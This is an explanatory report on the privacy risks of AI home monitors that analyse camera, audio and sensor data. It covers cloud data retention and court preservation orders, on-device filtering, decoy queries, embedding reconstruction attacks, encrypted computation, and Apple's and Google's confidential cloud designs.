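Providers promise to delete data unless the law requires them to keep it. In 2025 this exception applied for several months to most people who used OpenAI's products. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted the company to keep conversations that might contain evidence. A US court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

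According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as businesses that used the API without a zero-retention agreement. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. OpenAI appealed, arguing that the demand conflicted with its promises to users.

The two sides eventually agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025, under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving outputs from certain accounts that the parties had agreed on, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal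 with news outlets* (2025). That October, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the stored data and that it was not then giving the data to the newspaper or the court. New filings in the lawsuit were still appearing a year later, as OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* shows.

Suppose a US vendor had sent the woman's clip to OpenAI in June 2025 under the standard API terms. OpenAI would normally have deleted the model's answer, "elderly woman on floor beside bed, not moving", by July. Under the order, it would have had to keep that answer because of a dispute over newspaper articles, although neither the woman nor the vendor was involved in the dispute. A promise in the vendor's privacy policy to delete data after 30 days would have been wrong, even if made in good faith.

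The case is also the best practical argument for zero retention. OpenAI had no stored copies to preserve from customers with zero retention, so their users were unaffected.

### A searchable account of life at home

Security cameras have sent footage to company servers for years, but language models make it much easier to search. At the prototype's rate, a year of clips from one bedroom comes to about 430 hours of video, and anyone looking for a particular visitor would have to watch much of it. If a model writes 100 words about each clip, the year's descriptions take up about 50 MB of text. An employee looking for bedrooms or a former partner looking for overnight guests could search that text in moments.

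A written description can also reveal far more than a fixed label. A hub that reports one of four states every minute sends at most 2,880 bits a day. A single 600-character description, at 8 bits per character, can hold up to 4,800 bits, though it will not use all of that capacity. The designer of a four-state sensor knows in advance everything it could report, but nobody knows this for a language model. For example, a model's description of a fall may also include the wine bottle on the bedside table.

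This kind of access is spreading quickly through Google's consumer products. Google's June release notes, reproduced by Droid Life (2026), extended voice questions about the home from the United States to all supported countries. A user can ask "What happened while I was at work today?" and hear a summary from a speaker, or ask what a camera can see at that moment. The notes describe what the features are for but not how often the answers are right.

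These systems are also starting to store information over time. The same month, Google's cameras gained a feature called "Pet Memory" (Diaz, 2026, *Google Home's latest update brings AI 'Memory' for your fur babies*). Storing information about a dog is fairly harmless, but a health monitor would need to keep information about the woman's habits. The vendor would therefore have to keep some record of every day, even if it deleted each clip within the hour.

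From several weeks of descriptions, a model can infer things that no single clip shows. It could summarise four bathroom trips a night, unopened post and unanswered calls as "seems withdrawn, possible depression". Zhu and Callison-Burch point out that pauses, hesitations and changes of tone can signal confusion or uncertainty, and a transcript drops most of these. A multimodal LLM can still use them if the vendor sends it the recording itself.

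The language model's conclusion may be wrong because its input leaves out whatever the sensors missed, such as the dog walks in the study by Li and colleagues. A mistaken report of "possible depression" exposes the person being monitored as much as a correct one, and that person may find it harder to dispute a fluent paragraph than a number from a sensor.

### Where Amazon and Google run their home features

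When Amazon ended local voice processing for Alexa in March 2025, it told customers by email that new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

Few people lost the option to process recordings locally. According to SecurityWeek, it worked on only three Echo models, for US customers with the device set to English, and Amazon said less than 0.03% of customers used it. That figure is weak evidence that people do not care about local processing, because most owners could not have chosen it. The remaining privacy setting, which tells Amazon not to save recordings, disables voice ID, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. Amazon's explanation concerns Alexa and does not establish where the AI features of its Ring cameras run.

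Google's camera descriptions and search results also depend on its cloud, according to the smart home website Automated Home. Google stores the footage there for the period the subscription covers, such as 30 or 60 days.

Text about the footage may be kept longer than the footage itself. Google says it collects transcripts of conversations with Gemini for Home, as well as the assistant's answers. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, this activity is stored for 18 months by default when the Home History setting is on. If the daughter asks what her mother did on Tuesday, Google could keep the answer for over a year longer than the video it describes. With Home History off, Google keeps the activity for up to 24 hours.

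While Home History is on, Google also uses this activity to train generative AI models, and human reviewers may read some of it. Google excludes video footage, audio recordings and personally identifiable information from both uses unless the user separately agrees. It does not mention written descriptions of the footage in this exclusion, so it is unclear whether a sentence such as "a person helps an older woman out of bed", which contains no name or picture, would be covered. Google does not train on unidentified guests' conversations with the assistant, though it stores the transcripts temporarily.

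Google's bedside display, the second-generation Nest Hub, can listen for coughing and snoring at night, but it analyses the sound on the device and sends Google only the events it detects. A small model can do this because it needs to recognise only a few kinds of sound, whereas the camera service has to answer any question a subscriber asks, including questions nobody anticipated when the camera made the recording.

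## Filtering data at home before a cloud model sees it

A vendor can also use a hybrid design, in which a small model on the hub handles most events and a cloud model receives a reduced request only for those the small model cannot process. After the fall at 2 a.m., the hub could cover the woman's face, send a few codes instead of the clip, mix the real query with invented ones, or process the image partway and upload the intermediate numbers. How well each method protects her depends on what the recipient can infer from what the hub uploads.

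### Removing names, faces and voices

Redaction software on the hub looks for identifying details and hides them before the upload. It replaces names and addresses in text with placeholders, and blurs or covers faces in video. Any details it misses still reach the cloud, and Meta's automatic blurring reportedly missed some faces.

A placeholder can still identify a person. *CoSense-LLM* (Akgul, Eplik and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system that replaces a name with a label such as "Resident A in Room 12", which anyone with the care home's room list can trace back to the resident. The vendor does not need the list, because each request arrives through a customer's account. Redaction gives more protection against the model provider, which may see only the vendor's account, as long as the text contains no other clues.

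To disguise a voice, software converts speech into a representation of its sounds or words, discards the part that describes the speaker, and synthesises the same sentence in another voice. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, tested two such systems on 4,949 English speakers. For each system, they trained speaker-recognition models on speech it had disguised, then used the models to match each test speaker to one person in a group of known people. The groups ranged in size from 21 to 22,024.

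The attack failed for most people when it had one utterance per speaker, but with five it found the right person in all 55 trials for most people. A bedroom microphone could collect five utterances during one phone call, and an attacker would have to tell apart perhaps four regular voices instead of thousands. The attacker would still need a recording of each person labeled with their name.

A vendor could not easily warn the people most at risk, because which speakers are easy to identify depends on the set-up. Dufour and colleagues tested 18 set-ups, combining two voice disguises, three attack models and three amounts of speech. Only five speakers were easy to identify in all 18, but 86.9% were easy to identify in at least one.

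Earlier tests overstated how well voice disguises protect speakers because the attack models were weak. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) reports that stronger models from a 2025 contest made substantially fewer errors in recognizing speakers disguised by each of the seven systems tested. Changing the sound of a voice can leave its rhythm and the length of its sounds intact, and these help to identify the speaker. Disguising them too could hide new pauses and slower speech, which a doctor using a health monitor may want to know about.

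Disguised speech can also reveal the speaker's personal characteristics. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026), an attack inferred a profile of each speaker from disguised speech and compared it with reference profiles. In some cases it made no more errors than it did with the original speech. Earlier work cited by Dufour and colleagues found that some people can be identified from their words alone, so sending only a transcript would not protect them.

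### Sending codes instead of recordings

CoSense-LLM sends less than a transcript. Akgul and colleagues ran it in two apartments, an office and a small clinic, with sensors that included Wi-Fi receivers, wristbands and microphones. Moving bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals, so the receivers can pick up activity without a camera. The system keeps only the loudness pattern of the sound, not the speech, and processes the data in four-second windows:

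1. Small neural networks turn the signals into embeddings and combine them.
2. The program replaces the combined embeddings with 16 codes. Each code is the number of the closest entry in a learned table of 256 or 512 entries.
3. A small language model on the device explains the event. If it is unsure, the program first looks up local documents, such as the site's instructions for falls.
4. If the result is still too uncertain, the device sends a compact request to a cloud model.

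With a table of 512 entries, the 16 codes for one window carry at most 16 × log₂ 512 = 144 bits. That is far less than a clip contains, but 72 times the 2-bit maximum for a report with four possible states. Because training determines what the codes stand for, it is hard to list everything they could reveal.

Akgul and colleagues say in their summary that the system transmits only codes and redacted metadata. But when they describe a cloud request, they also include a few compressed embeddings and short excerpts from the local documents. Those excerpts may include notes on earlier incidents, which a family might consider more private than the codes.

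The device overwrites raw sensor data after 12 hours. If someone authorises a copy for debugging, the system encrypts it and deletes it after 72 hours. Both periods are long for a home device, though short for a company's server. The Raspberry Pi monitor described earlier, for example, releases each frame from memory as soon as it has analysed it.

The system recognised events better than a cloud model that received text descriptions of the signals. Its F1 score, which combines the share of events a system catches with the share of its reports that are right, was 0.83 in the homes, against 0.75 for the cloud model. The scores were 0.80 and 0.71 in the office, and 0.84 and 0.75 in the clinic. The cloud model received no video, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a multimodal LLM would do with a clip. Real falls were so rare that Akgul and colleagues make no claim about accuracy on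 them.

A typical answer took 310 milliseconds on the device alone and 745 when the device consulted the cloud. The evidence on privacy is weaker, because Akgul and colleagues did not measure what an outsider could learn from the codes. They counted transfers of raw signals, which the design already rules out, and scanned requests for personal identifiers.

### When to ask the cloud

Every hybrid system needs a rule for when to send a request, usually called an escalation rule. In general form, the hub should send one if

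ΔA > w_p P + w_d D + w_m M.

ΔA is the expected gain in accuracy from asking the cloud model. P is the loss of privacy, D the delay and M the money the request costs. The weights w_p, w_d and w_m put these on the same scale as accuracy.

For example, suppose the hub has an 80% chance of classifying a possible fall correctly and the cloud model would raise that to 95%, a gain of 0.15. Let the privacy loss be 1 for the full clip, and let delay and money together add a penalty of 0.02. If the privacy weight w_p is 0.1, the total penalty is 0.12, which is less than the gain, so the hub sends the clip. If w_p is 0.2, the penalty rises to 0.22 and the hub keeps the clip at home. At that higher weight, sending a redacted sentence with a privacy loss of 0.2 would reduce the penalty to 0.06, but it might improve accuracy much less.

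CoSense-LLM uses a version of this rule. It estimates uncertainty from how widely the local models spread their probabilities over different answers. It then weighs the expected error against a combined measure of delay, energy, the amount of text and a privacy score. Akgul and colleagues set the decision thresholds themselves, using recordings from a separate day.

In a commercial product, the vendor would normally set the weights. The correct value of w_p cannot be determined by experiment, because it represents how much the resident minds being seen. The vendor pays the cloud bill and takes the blame for a missed fall but does not bear the resident's loss of privacy, so it has a reason to set w_p low. The vendor could also change the value in an update. It would be better to let the resident set rules in advance, for instance that the hub may send a clip after a suspected fall but never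 from the bathroom.

The rule also affects which moments leave the home. A small model will usually be confident about a woman asleep in bed and less confident about two people struggling with a nightgown. CoSense-LLM used the cloud more often during unfamiliar events and suspected falls. A vendor that uploads 1% of events may therefore be uploading some of the most sensitive ones.

### Hiding a request among decoys

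*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes HomeLLaMA, a system built to carry out vague commands such as "Let the party begin." The user decides each time whether HomeLLaMA queries a cloud model. HomeLLaMA is not ambient AI, because it waits for commands, but a home monitor could query a cloud model in the same way.

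The local model is LLaMA3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues trained it further on about 14,000 examples that GPT-4 had produced, each pairing a command with the relevant household devices. It proposes a plan, which the user can accept, correct or reject. After a rejection, HomeLLaMA asks for permission to consult GPT-4. If the user agrees, a component called PrivShield prepares the request:

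1. The local model rewrites the command in plain wording without personal information.
2. It invents N unrelated household commands as decoys.
3. PrivShield numbers all the commands, shuffles them and remembers which one is real.
4. GPT-4 writes a plan for every command.
5. PrivShield keeps the plan for the real command, and the local model adapts it to the devices in the home.

The user's profile and list of devices never leave the house. In a 25-day trial with ten people, requests to GPT-4 fell almost to zero by the 50th command as the system learned their preferences. Commands processed at home need no decoys, so the drop in requests may have protected the participants more than PrivShield did.

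Huang and colleagues measured the quality of a plan with the score (R − W)/(R + W), where R is the number of relevant devices in the plan and W the number of irrelevant ones. Without cloud help, HomeLLaMA scored 0.51, which means that about three quarters of the devices it named were relevant. A setting that makes its answers more varied raised the score to 0.55. Its performance was similar to GPT-3.5's but below that of the better cloud assistants.

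The score ignores devices that a plan leaves out, so a plan that only switches on the lights gets a perfect 1 if lights are relevant. Huang and colleagues mainly criticized untrained small models for naming too few devices, so the score may understate the advantage of the cloud assistants.

Huang and colleagues tested the decoys by using GPT-4 as an attacker. They sent it lists with 2, 4, 9 or 19 decoys and told it to pick the real command, look for differences between human and machine wording, and use any patterns from earlier rounds. Without decoys, an observer always knows the real command, but with them GPT-4 was right far less often. Its accuracy fell further with more decoys or a stronger local model, and did not improve with more rounds.

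Ideally, the real command looks exactly like the N decoys, and a guess has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being right. Real households are more predictable. If the observer considers the real command r times as plausible as each decoy, the chance rises to r/(r + N). At 2 a.m., a request to light the way to the bathroom could easily be 20 times as plausible as one to start the sprinklers.

| Decoys | Chance in the ideal case | Chance if the real command is 20 times as plausible |
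|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 91% |
| 4 | 20% | 83% |
| 9 | 10% | 69% |
| 19 | 5% | 51% |

Repeating a request makes the real topic even easier to guess. Suppose the hub sends the same real request on three nights, each time with nine new decoys drawn at random from 90 other topics. An observer who suspects a nightly habit can rule out any topic that doesn't appear every night. Of the first night's nine decoys, an average of only 0.9 appear again on the second night, and 0.09 appear on all three. A guess among the remaining topics is right 10% of the time after one night, about 64% after two and 96% after three. The hub could prevent this by reusing the same decoys with the same request, or by storing GPT-4's first answer and reusing it.

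The GPT-4 attack did not test this weakness properly. The real commands came from a benchmark of 100 commands covering many situations, not from one household over successive evenings, so they contained little routine to discover. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks for a cool living room and the television at 9 p.m., then for locked doors and a comfortable bedroom at 10 p.m. Neither command contains a name, but together they suggest when the user goes to bed.

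Decoy clips would do little to protect privacy in video. A bedroom monitor that uploads 235 clips a day would have to upload 2,350 if it added nine decoys to each. The decoys might hide which night the woman being monitored fell, but the real clips would still show her face and how she lives.

### Running the first layers at home

A neural network processes an image in layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. In split inference, the hub runs the first layers and sends their output, a set of embeddings, to a server that runs the rest. The hub needs less computing power than it would to run the whole model, and the vendor can truthfully say that no image leaves the home.

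An attacker can pass his own pictures through the home half of the network, record the embeddings, and train a second network to turn embeddings back into pictures. He doesn't need to know how the home half works. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, did this for five vision networks with 68,410 pictures each and tested the result on 4,474 others. CLIP, an image-recognition model that had never been given the embeddings, classified the recovered picture the same way as the original about 80% of the time.

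Altering the embeddings before sending them helped only partly. Perera and colleagues scored how well another model could outline the objects in the recovered pictures. For one network, the score was 65.9% without protection and 60.2% with a defence that removes part of the embeddings. Very heavy compression reduced the score to 37.7% and lowered the network's own accuracy by less than one percentage point, so it seems the better of the two defences.

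The recovered pictures are not exact copies, because embeddings lack some of the original detail and the method fills the gaps with plausible inventions. A reconstruction of the woman's bedroom might show her lying on the floor with someone else's face, but it could still reveal that she was undressed or that a second person was in the room. Perera and colleagues also suggest a benign use, which is viewing a recovered picture to check an alert. A daughter looking for blood on the carpet would have to remember that the model might have invented it or left it out.

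Multimodal LLMs have the same weakness. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Chang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates attacks on four of them, including Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. These models divide a picture into patches, and much of the information about a patch stays in the embedding at the same position, so one attack rebuilds the picture patch by patch. It works best on the early layers, which are the ones a hub would run. Another attack generates a new picture with similar content. It also works on deeper layers, but it often gets the arrangement of objects wrong.

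Using fewer embeddings reduces the leak. When Qwen 2.5 VL represented small test pictures with 4 embeddings instead of 324, the average error of the reconstruction nearly doubled, from 0.066 to 0.121. But the model then has less detail to work with, which could matter if it has to distinguish a person on the floor from a heap of bedding. Luo and colleagues produced pictures of only 64 × 64 pixels, and their attacks worked less well on kinds of pictures missing from the training data. Text is easier to recover, and Luo and colleagues cite an earlier attack that reconstructed more than 95% of it from embeddings.

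A monitoring vendor would be in a stronger position than these attackers, because it supplies both halves of the network and can produce as many training pairs as it likes. It might not need many, since *Quantized-Tinyllava* (2025) describes a reconstruction model built with only 5,000 examples. Each embedding that model takes as input may look meaningless to a person, but it contains 27 × 27 × 1,280 = 933,120 numbers, more than twice the 442,368 colour values in the 384 × 384 picture the model produces.

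### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the clues that filtering leaves in the data. The hub encrypts its data and keeps the key. The server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and returns an encrypted answer that only the hub can decrypt. If the answer indicated a fall, the hub would have to raise the alarm, because the server could not read the answer.

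The obstacle to running a language model on encrypted data is speed. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues) reported that Llama-3-8B took 366.4 seconds to process an encrypted input of 128 tokens on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and input length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times include reading the input but not writing a reply.

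Gemma 3 uses 256 embeddings for one picture, so an 18-second clip at one frame per second would take up 4,608 positions, 36 times as many as a 128-token input. Even if processing time grew only in proportion to length, eight H100s would need about 15 minutes to read the clip, and a relative could reach the woman's home sooner than that.

Encrypting only part of a picture makes processing it much faster. In *Encrypt What Matters* (2026), VGG-11, an older image-recognition network, took 4,517.7 seconds to process a fully encrypted picture and 251.1 seconds when only a 32 × 32 pixel region was encrypted. However, the server could see everything outside that region, and about four minutes per picture is still too slow for a fall alarm.

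*CFE-PPAR* (Lin, Imaizumi and Kiya, 2026) proposes a lighter method. The device scrambles the video with secret keys, and the server runs a video model whose parameters the developer has transformed with the same keys. The model can recognise actions in the scrambled video without unscrambling it, even after ordinary video compression. But the server holds a model derived from the keys, and the model's output still reveals what the person is doing. A large multimodal LLM can answer within seconds only if the server decrypts the clip, at best inside a trusted execution environment.

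## Cloud servers designed so that the operator cannot read the data

An ordinary cloud server leaves the clip of the woman's fall readable in memory while a model analyses it. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor meant to prevent this. It keeps a program's memory encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, splits a server's memory into encrypted segments that only the virtual machines using them can read, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The program works on readable data inside its segment, which avoids the long delays of homomorphic encryption.

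The woman's hub must also be able to tell such a server from an ordinary one. It does this using attestation, which is signed evidence from the server's hardware about which software the server is running.

### One clip, from the hub to the reply

Details differ between systems, but a request generally works like this:

1. When the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The software also creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data, and a matching private key that stays in protected memory.
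2. The hub sends the server a new random number and asks for evidence.
3. The processor signs a statement with a key that its maker has certified. The statement contains the software's hash, the public key and the random number.
4. The hub checks the signature, looks for the hash on a list of approved software and confirms that the random number is the one it just sent. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
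5. The hub encrypts the clip with the public key.
6. The server decrypts the clip in protected memory, runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and erases the clip.

In symbols, the evidence is

Sign_k(H(software), public key, random number),

where k is the chip's signing key and H is the hash function. The random number stops anyone from reusing old evidence. The signature has to cover the public key as well. Otherwise an administrator could forward genuine evidence from a protected server with a public key of his own, and the hub would encrypt the clip to him.

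*confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a small journal app that already does these checks. When the user's computer is too old to run the model, the app sends text, images or audio to protected servers in Microsoft's cloud. It first verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what the machine booted, and evidence from the Nvidia graphics chip. The approved values it checks against are part of the open-source app, so the company cannot change them without visibly releasing a new version.

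If a check fails, the journal app sends nothing and does not switch to another service. If a fall monitor followed this rule, a failed check at 2 a.m. would leave the clip unanalysed unless the hub had a small model of its own.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless, because a program that copies every clip to a disk also has a valid hash. Somebody therefore has to inspect the approved software, and Apple and Google have given outsiders different amounts of access to do so.

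### Apple's five requirements

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. The original servers use Apple's chips and a reduced version of its operating systems. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements for the servers.

| Requirement | What it means | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards | The program deletes the request after replying; each restart makes the server's data disk unreadable |
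| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, not just policies | The server runs only code that Apple has signed; equipment outside it has no decryption keys |
| No privileged access | Staff cannot bypass the protections, even in an emergency | The server has no remote login, debugger or general-purpose log |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one person's requests | A relay hides the sender's address; single-use credentials replace the account; each request is readable by only a few servers |
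| Verifiable transparency | Outside researchers can check the software | Apple publishes every version; devices refuse servers that run anything else |

The server has a second way to erase data in case the first fails. It encrypts its data disk with a random key, which it replaces at every restart and never stores. Anything a faulty program writes to the disk is therefore readable only until the next restart. The server also regularly recycles the areas of memory that handle requests.

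Leaving out remote login is unusual, because engineers normally rely on it to repair servers. Apple illustrates the danger of remote login with an administrator who backs up a server during an outage and accidentally copies users' data. Only logs and measurements that Apple has defined in advance can leave its servers. An employee like the one at Ring would have no archive of bedroom recordings and no tool for viewing them.

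Apple also plans for a skilled attacker who gets physical access to a server and reads what it is processing. Before sealing each machine, the company takes high-resolution images of its components and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the machine again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. If an attacker succeeds anyway, the fourth requirement is supposed to stop them from steering a particular person's requests to that machine.

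The single-use credentials rely on blind signatures, which let a device prove that it is entitled to use the service without revealing which device it is. In a simplified version, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third number, d, secret. The device chooses a random credential m and a random number r, and sends the issuer m·rᵉ. The issuer signs this by raising it to the power d:

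(m·rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ·r (mod n).

The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. When the device later presents the signature, the server can check it with e. But the issuer has never seen m, so it cannot match the credential to the device that requested it.

Distributing requests at random across many servers protects someone who asks a few questions a day better than someone whose bedroom is monitored, because the monitor sends far more requests. If an attacker controls one server in 1,000, each clip has a 0.1% chance of reaching that server. From a monitor that uploads about 7,000 clips a month, the attacker would receive about seven. The attacker could not choose the household, and the clips would arrive without a name or address, but they could still show the person's face.

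To meet the fifth requirement, Apple keeps a public log of software hashes in which any deletion can be detected. A device encrypts its request only to servers running software whose hash is in the log. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant update is released, if that is sooner. A harmful version could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders could examine it. They would then have lasting proof of what it did, which should deter Apple but would come too late to protect the first people affected.

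Owners of Apple devices can check Private Cloud Compute themselves only to a limited extent. They can export a report of the requests their device has sent to it, and the device may show an alert if it detects inconsistencies with the service.

### Google's version and the review by NCC Group

Google's Private AI Compute has similar aims. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes front-end servers, protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, that pass requests to Gemini models running on Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Google says the TPUs have protections "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment). Staff cannot log in to these machines, and the system discards a user's data when the session ends. Outside companies run relays that hide the sender's address, and devices authenticate with anonymous tokens, which also use blind signatures.

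Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the system. The firm's report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), describes 100 person-days of work by ten consultants and lists 11 findings: three of medium risk, four of low risk and four for information only. The review did not cover the AMD platform or the phone apps that use the service.

In the version of Google's design that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, the main difference from Apple's was who checked the servers. An Apple device compares a server's evidence with a public log, whereas the phone in Google's design relies on Google's own systems to check the server. The phone trusts a public key built into its software or settings. One Google system holds the private key and uses it only for servers that another Google system, Borg Prime, has approved after checking their attestation.

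Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data. For example, Google could have Borg Prime approve a modified front-end server that sends copies of the data elsewhere. They consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware can add a way to extract data from it.

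The most important privacy weakness found was the timing of requests. A phone first contacts one server for a token, then sends its request through a relay to another. The first server can identify the device but doesn't receive the request, while the second receives the request but can't identify the device. Blind signatures stop anyone from matching the tokens, but an insider who could see both servers' records could compare the times. If only one person used the service at that moment, the match would be obvious. Each of the connection's four steps narrows the range of possible matches.

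The consultants rated this a medium risk that would be hard to exploit. Google replied that simultaneous requests from many users add enough noise to make matching difficult. Anderson and colleagues understood that Google was developing a fix, but still called timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system, partly because a lone insider could try to exploit it with little chance of detection.

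Google's reply is less reassuring for home monitoring than for phones. Anderson and colleagues warn that people who predictably send unusual requests, such as large uploads, are easier to pick out. A hub that uploads a 4.5 MB clip whenever the woman gets up at night would send requests of this kind. The system also did not pad messages to a standard size, so an observer could estimate the length of each request and answer.

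The review also shows how much auditors have to trust the operator. The consultants checked whether a crash would save users' data to a file by watching a shared screen while Google crashed the programs. They saw no copy of the memory, but the crash tool displayed error messages. Google says its software removes user data from those messages. At the time, only Google and auditors it gave internal access to could verify whether the running software was genuine.

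Google and a relay company could identify a user by combining their records. Anderson and colleagues think this would most likely happen under a court order. A court could not make Google preserve clips that its servers had already erased, whereas OpenAI still had chats that a court could order it to preserve. The court would have to order the companies to start collecting new information.

*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has since published a tamper-proof record of its server software, and that devices will be able to verify the software before sending personal data. That would bring the design closer to Apple's.

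### Apple's software in Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to machines that Google owns. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding requests now run on Nvidia graphics chips in Google Cloud, using models that Apple built with technology from Google's Gemini. The five requirements remain the same. The protection comes from security features in the Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips, and from Titan, a Google security chip that checks how each machine starts. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Google and Apple also developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

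Apple previously designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centre. On Google's machines, it still controls the software, because Apple devices accept only versions that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the machines in the system. Evidence about any component that could leak users' data must come from hardware made by at least two independent companies, so one maker's stolen signing key is not enough to fake it. This does not protect against a flaw in the chip that processes the clip, and users now depend on more companies than before.

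Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during the summer preview. People who used the system on Google's machines in June may therefore have had weaker protection than Apple described in its five requirements.

### When the server keeps a memory

Both systems originally protected data by not retaining it, so an intruder who took over a server could read new requests but not earlier ones. Google had erased all context at the end of each task, but in September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a "persistent memory layer" that would let an assistant remember earlier sessions and continue on another device.

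In the plan Pogorelec describes, each user gets an encrypted database in the cloud, and only the user's devices hold the keys. When a model needs the stored data, the device opens an encrypted channel to a protected server. The server decrypts the data in isolated memory, answers the request, saves anything new and encrypts the database again. Google's examples, which are possible uses rather than products, include looking at assembly instructions through smart glasses and later opening them on a laptop.

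A health monitor could use such a memory for its record of the woman's habits. If the design works, Google would store that record without being able to read it. Deletion could also be more reliable than on an ordinary server, because once every device had destroyed its key, even a forgotten backup would be unreadable. Amazon, by contrast, had to find and erase each copy of its Alexa data.

But adding a memory weakens the guarantee in three ways. First, a successful attack can expose more data. An intruder inside the protected server would otherwise see one clip at a time, but may now see months of descriptions whenever the server opens the memory database. A monitor that consulted the database for every clip would open it 235 times a day. Google could limit the damage by decrypting only the entries a request needs.

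Courts can also demand stored data, and thieves can steal it. Google could hand over only the encrypted database, but anyone who also obtained an unlocked phone holding the key might be able to read it. If that phone belonged to a daughter, she would control her mother's data, and her mother might be unable to open or delete it.

The third problem is keeping requests anonymous. Anderson and colleagues considered it a strength that nobody could tell whether two requests came from the same person. A server that fetches the same person's database every night needs some way to find it, and whatever it uses could link that person's requests even without a name. Cryptographic methods can hide which record a server fetches, but they add computation to every request.

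### What the household still has to trust

The privacy of these servers depends first on trusting the chip. If AMD, Intel or Nvidia made a mistake in the hardware or lost control of a signing key, a hub could accept false evidence. Large companies depend on these makers too. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's first confidential TPU relies on AMD processors. Even a chip that works as designed can leak information through side effects such as timing. *SNPeek*, by Zhang, Cheu and colleagues from Google and academia, studies these leaks.

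The woman's privacy also depends on the physical security of the data centre. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secrets from several makers' protected processors, and Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Her hub cannot check most of the locks, guards and tamper switches meant to prevent such access.

Publishing software also helps only if someone competent reads it. Apple publishes all of its server programs as machine code, but only some of the source code, which is much easier to inspect. The hash proves that the server runs the published program, but researchers still have to find out whether that program ever copies a clip.

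Finally, the hub must be secure. It sees every clip before encryption and carries out the checks, so an intruder who controls it can skip them or send a second copy elsewhere. Google is trying to reduce this risk on phones. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a protected area that should keep personal data safe even if an attacker takes over the phone's operating system. A cheap hub may have no similar protection.

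### Whether home monitors use these servers

Apple comes closest among the makers of home camera software. In June 2026 it announced that its Home app would write descriptions of recorded clips and let users search them, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Add AI Video Descriptions and Smarter Notifications to Home App* (2026). MacRumors' *iOS 27 AI Camera Summaries Cost $9.99 for One Camera* (2026) lists people, animals, vehicles, packages and general motion as the categories the feature recognises. It does not list falls, though a description might mention that someone is on the floor.

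Much of the analysis appears to be local. iDrop News' *Apple Intelligence Wakes HomeKit Secure Video from Its Timeline Nightmare* reports that users have to opt in and that an Apple TV acting as the home hub does a lot of the processing. It is unclear whether the rest ever goes to Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that its AI features may send requests there when a device lacks the power to handle them, but its example is generating an image, not analysing camera footage. Chawake (2026), in *Apple Intelligence Home camera features need pricey iCloud+ plans*, confirmed in November that the camera features require a paid iCloud+ plan. This is little evidence that they use Private Cloud Compute, because Apple already required a paid plan for storing camera footage.

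An owner could look for camera requests in the report that Apple lets users export. An empty report would not prove that no clips were sent, because the Apple TV might have sent them itself.

Google launched the service with two Pixel phone features, Magic Cue and Recorder, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. The service's technical description lists audio and a person's "ambient environment" among the information a helpful assistant may need, so home monitoring would be a natural extension. But Google's current home service lets human reviewers read some user activity, which is hard to reconcile with a system that hides data from Google.

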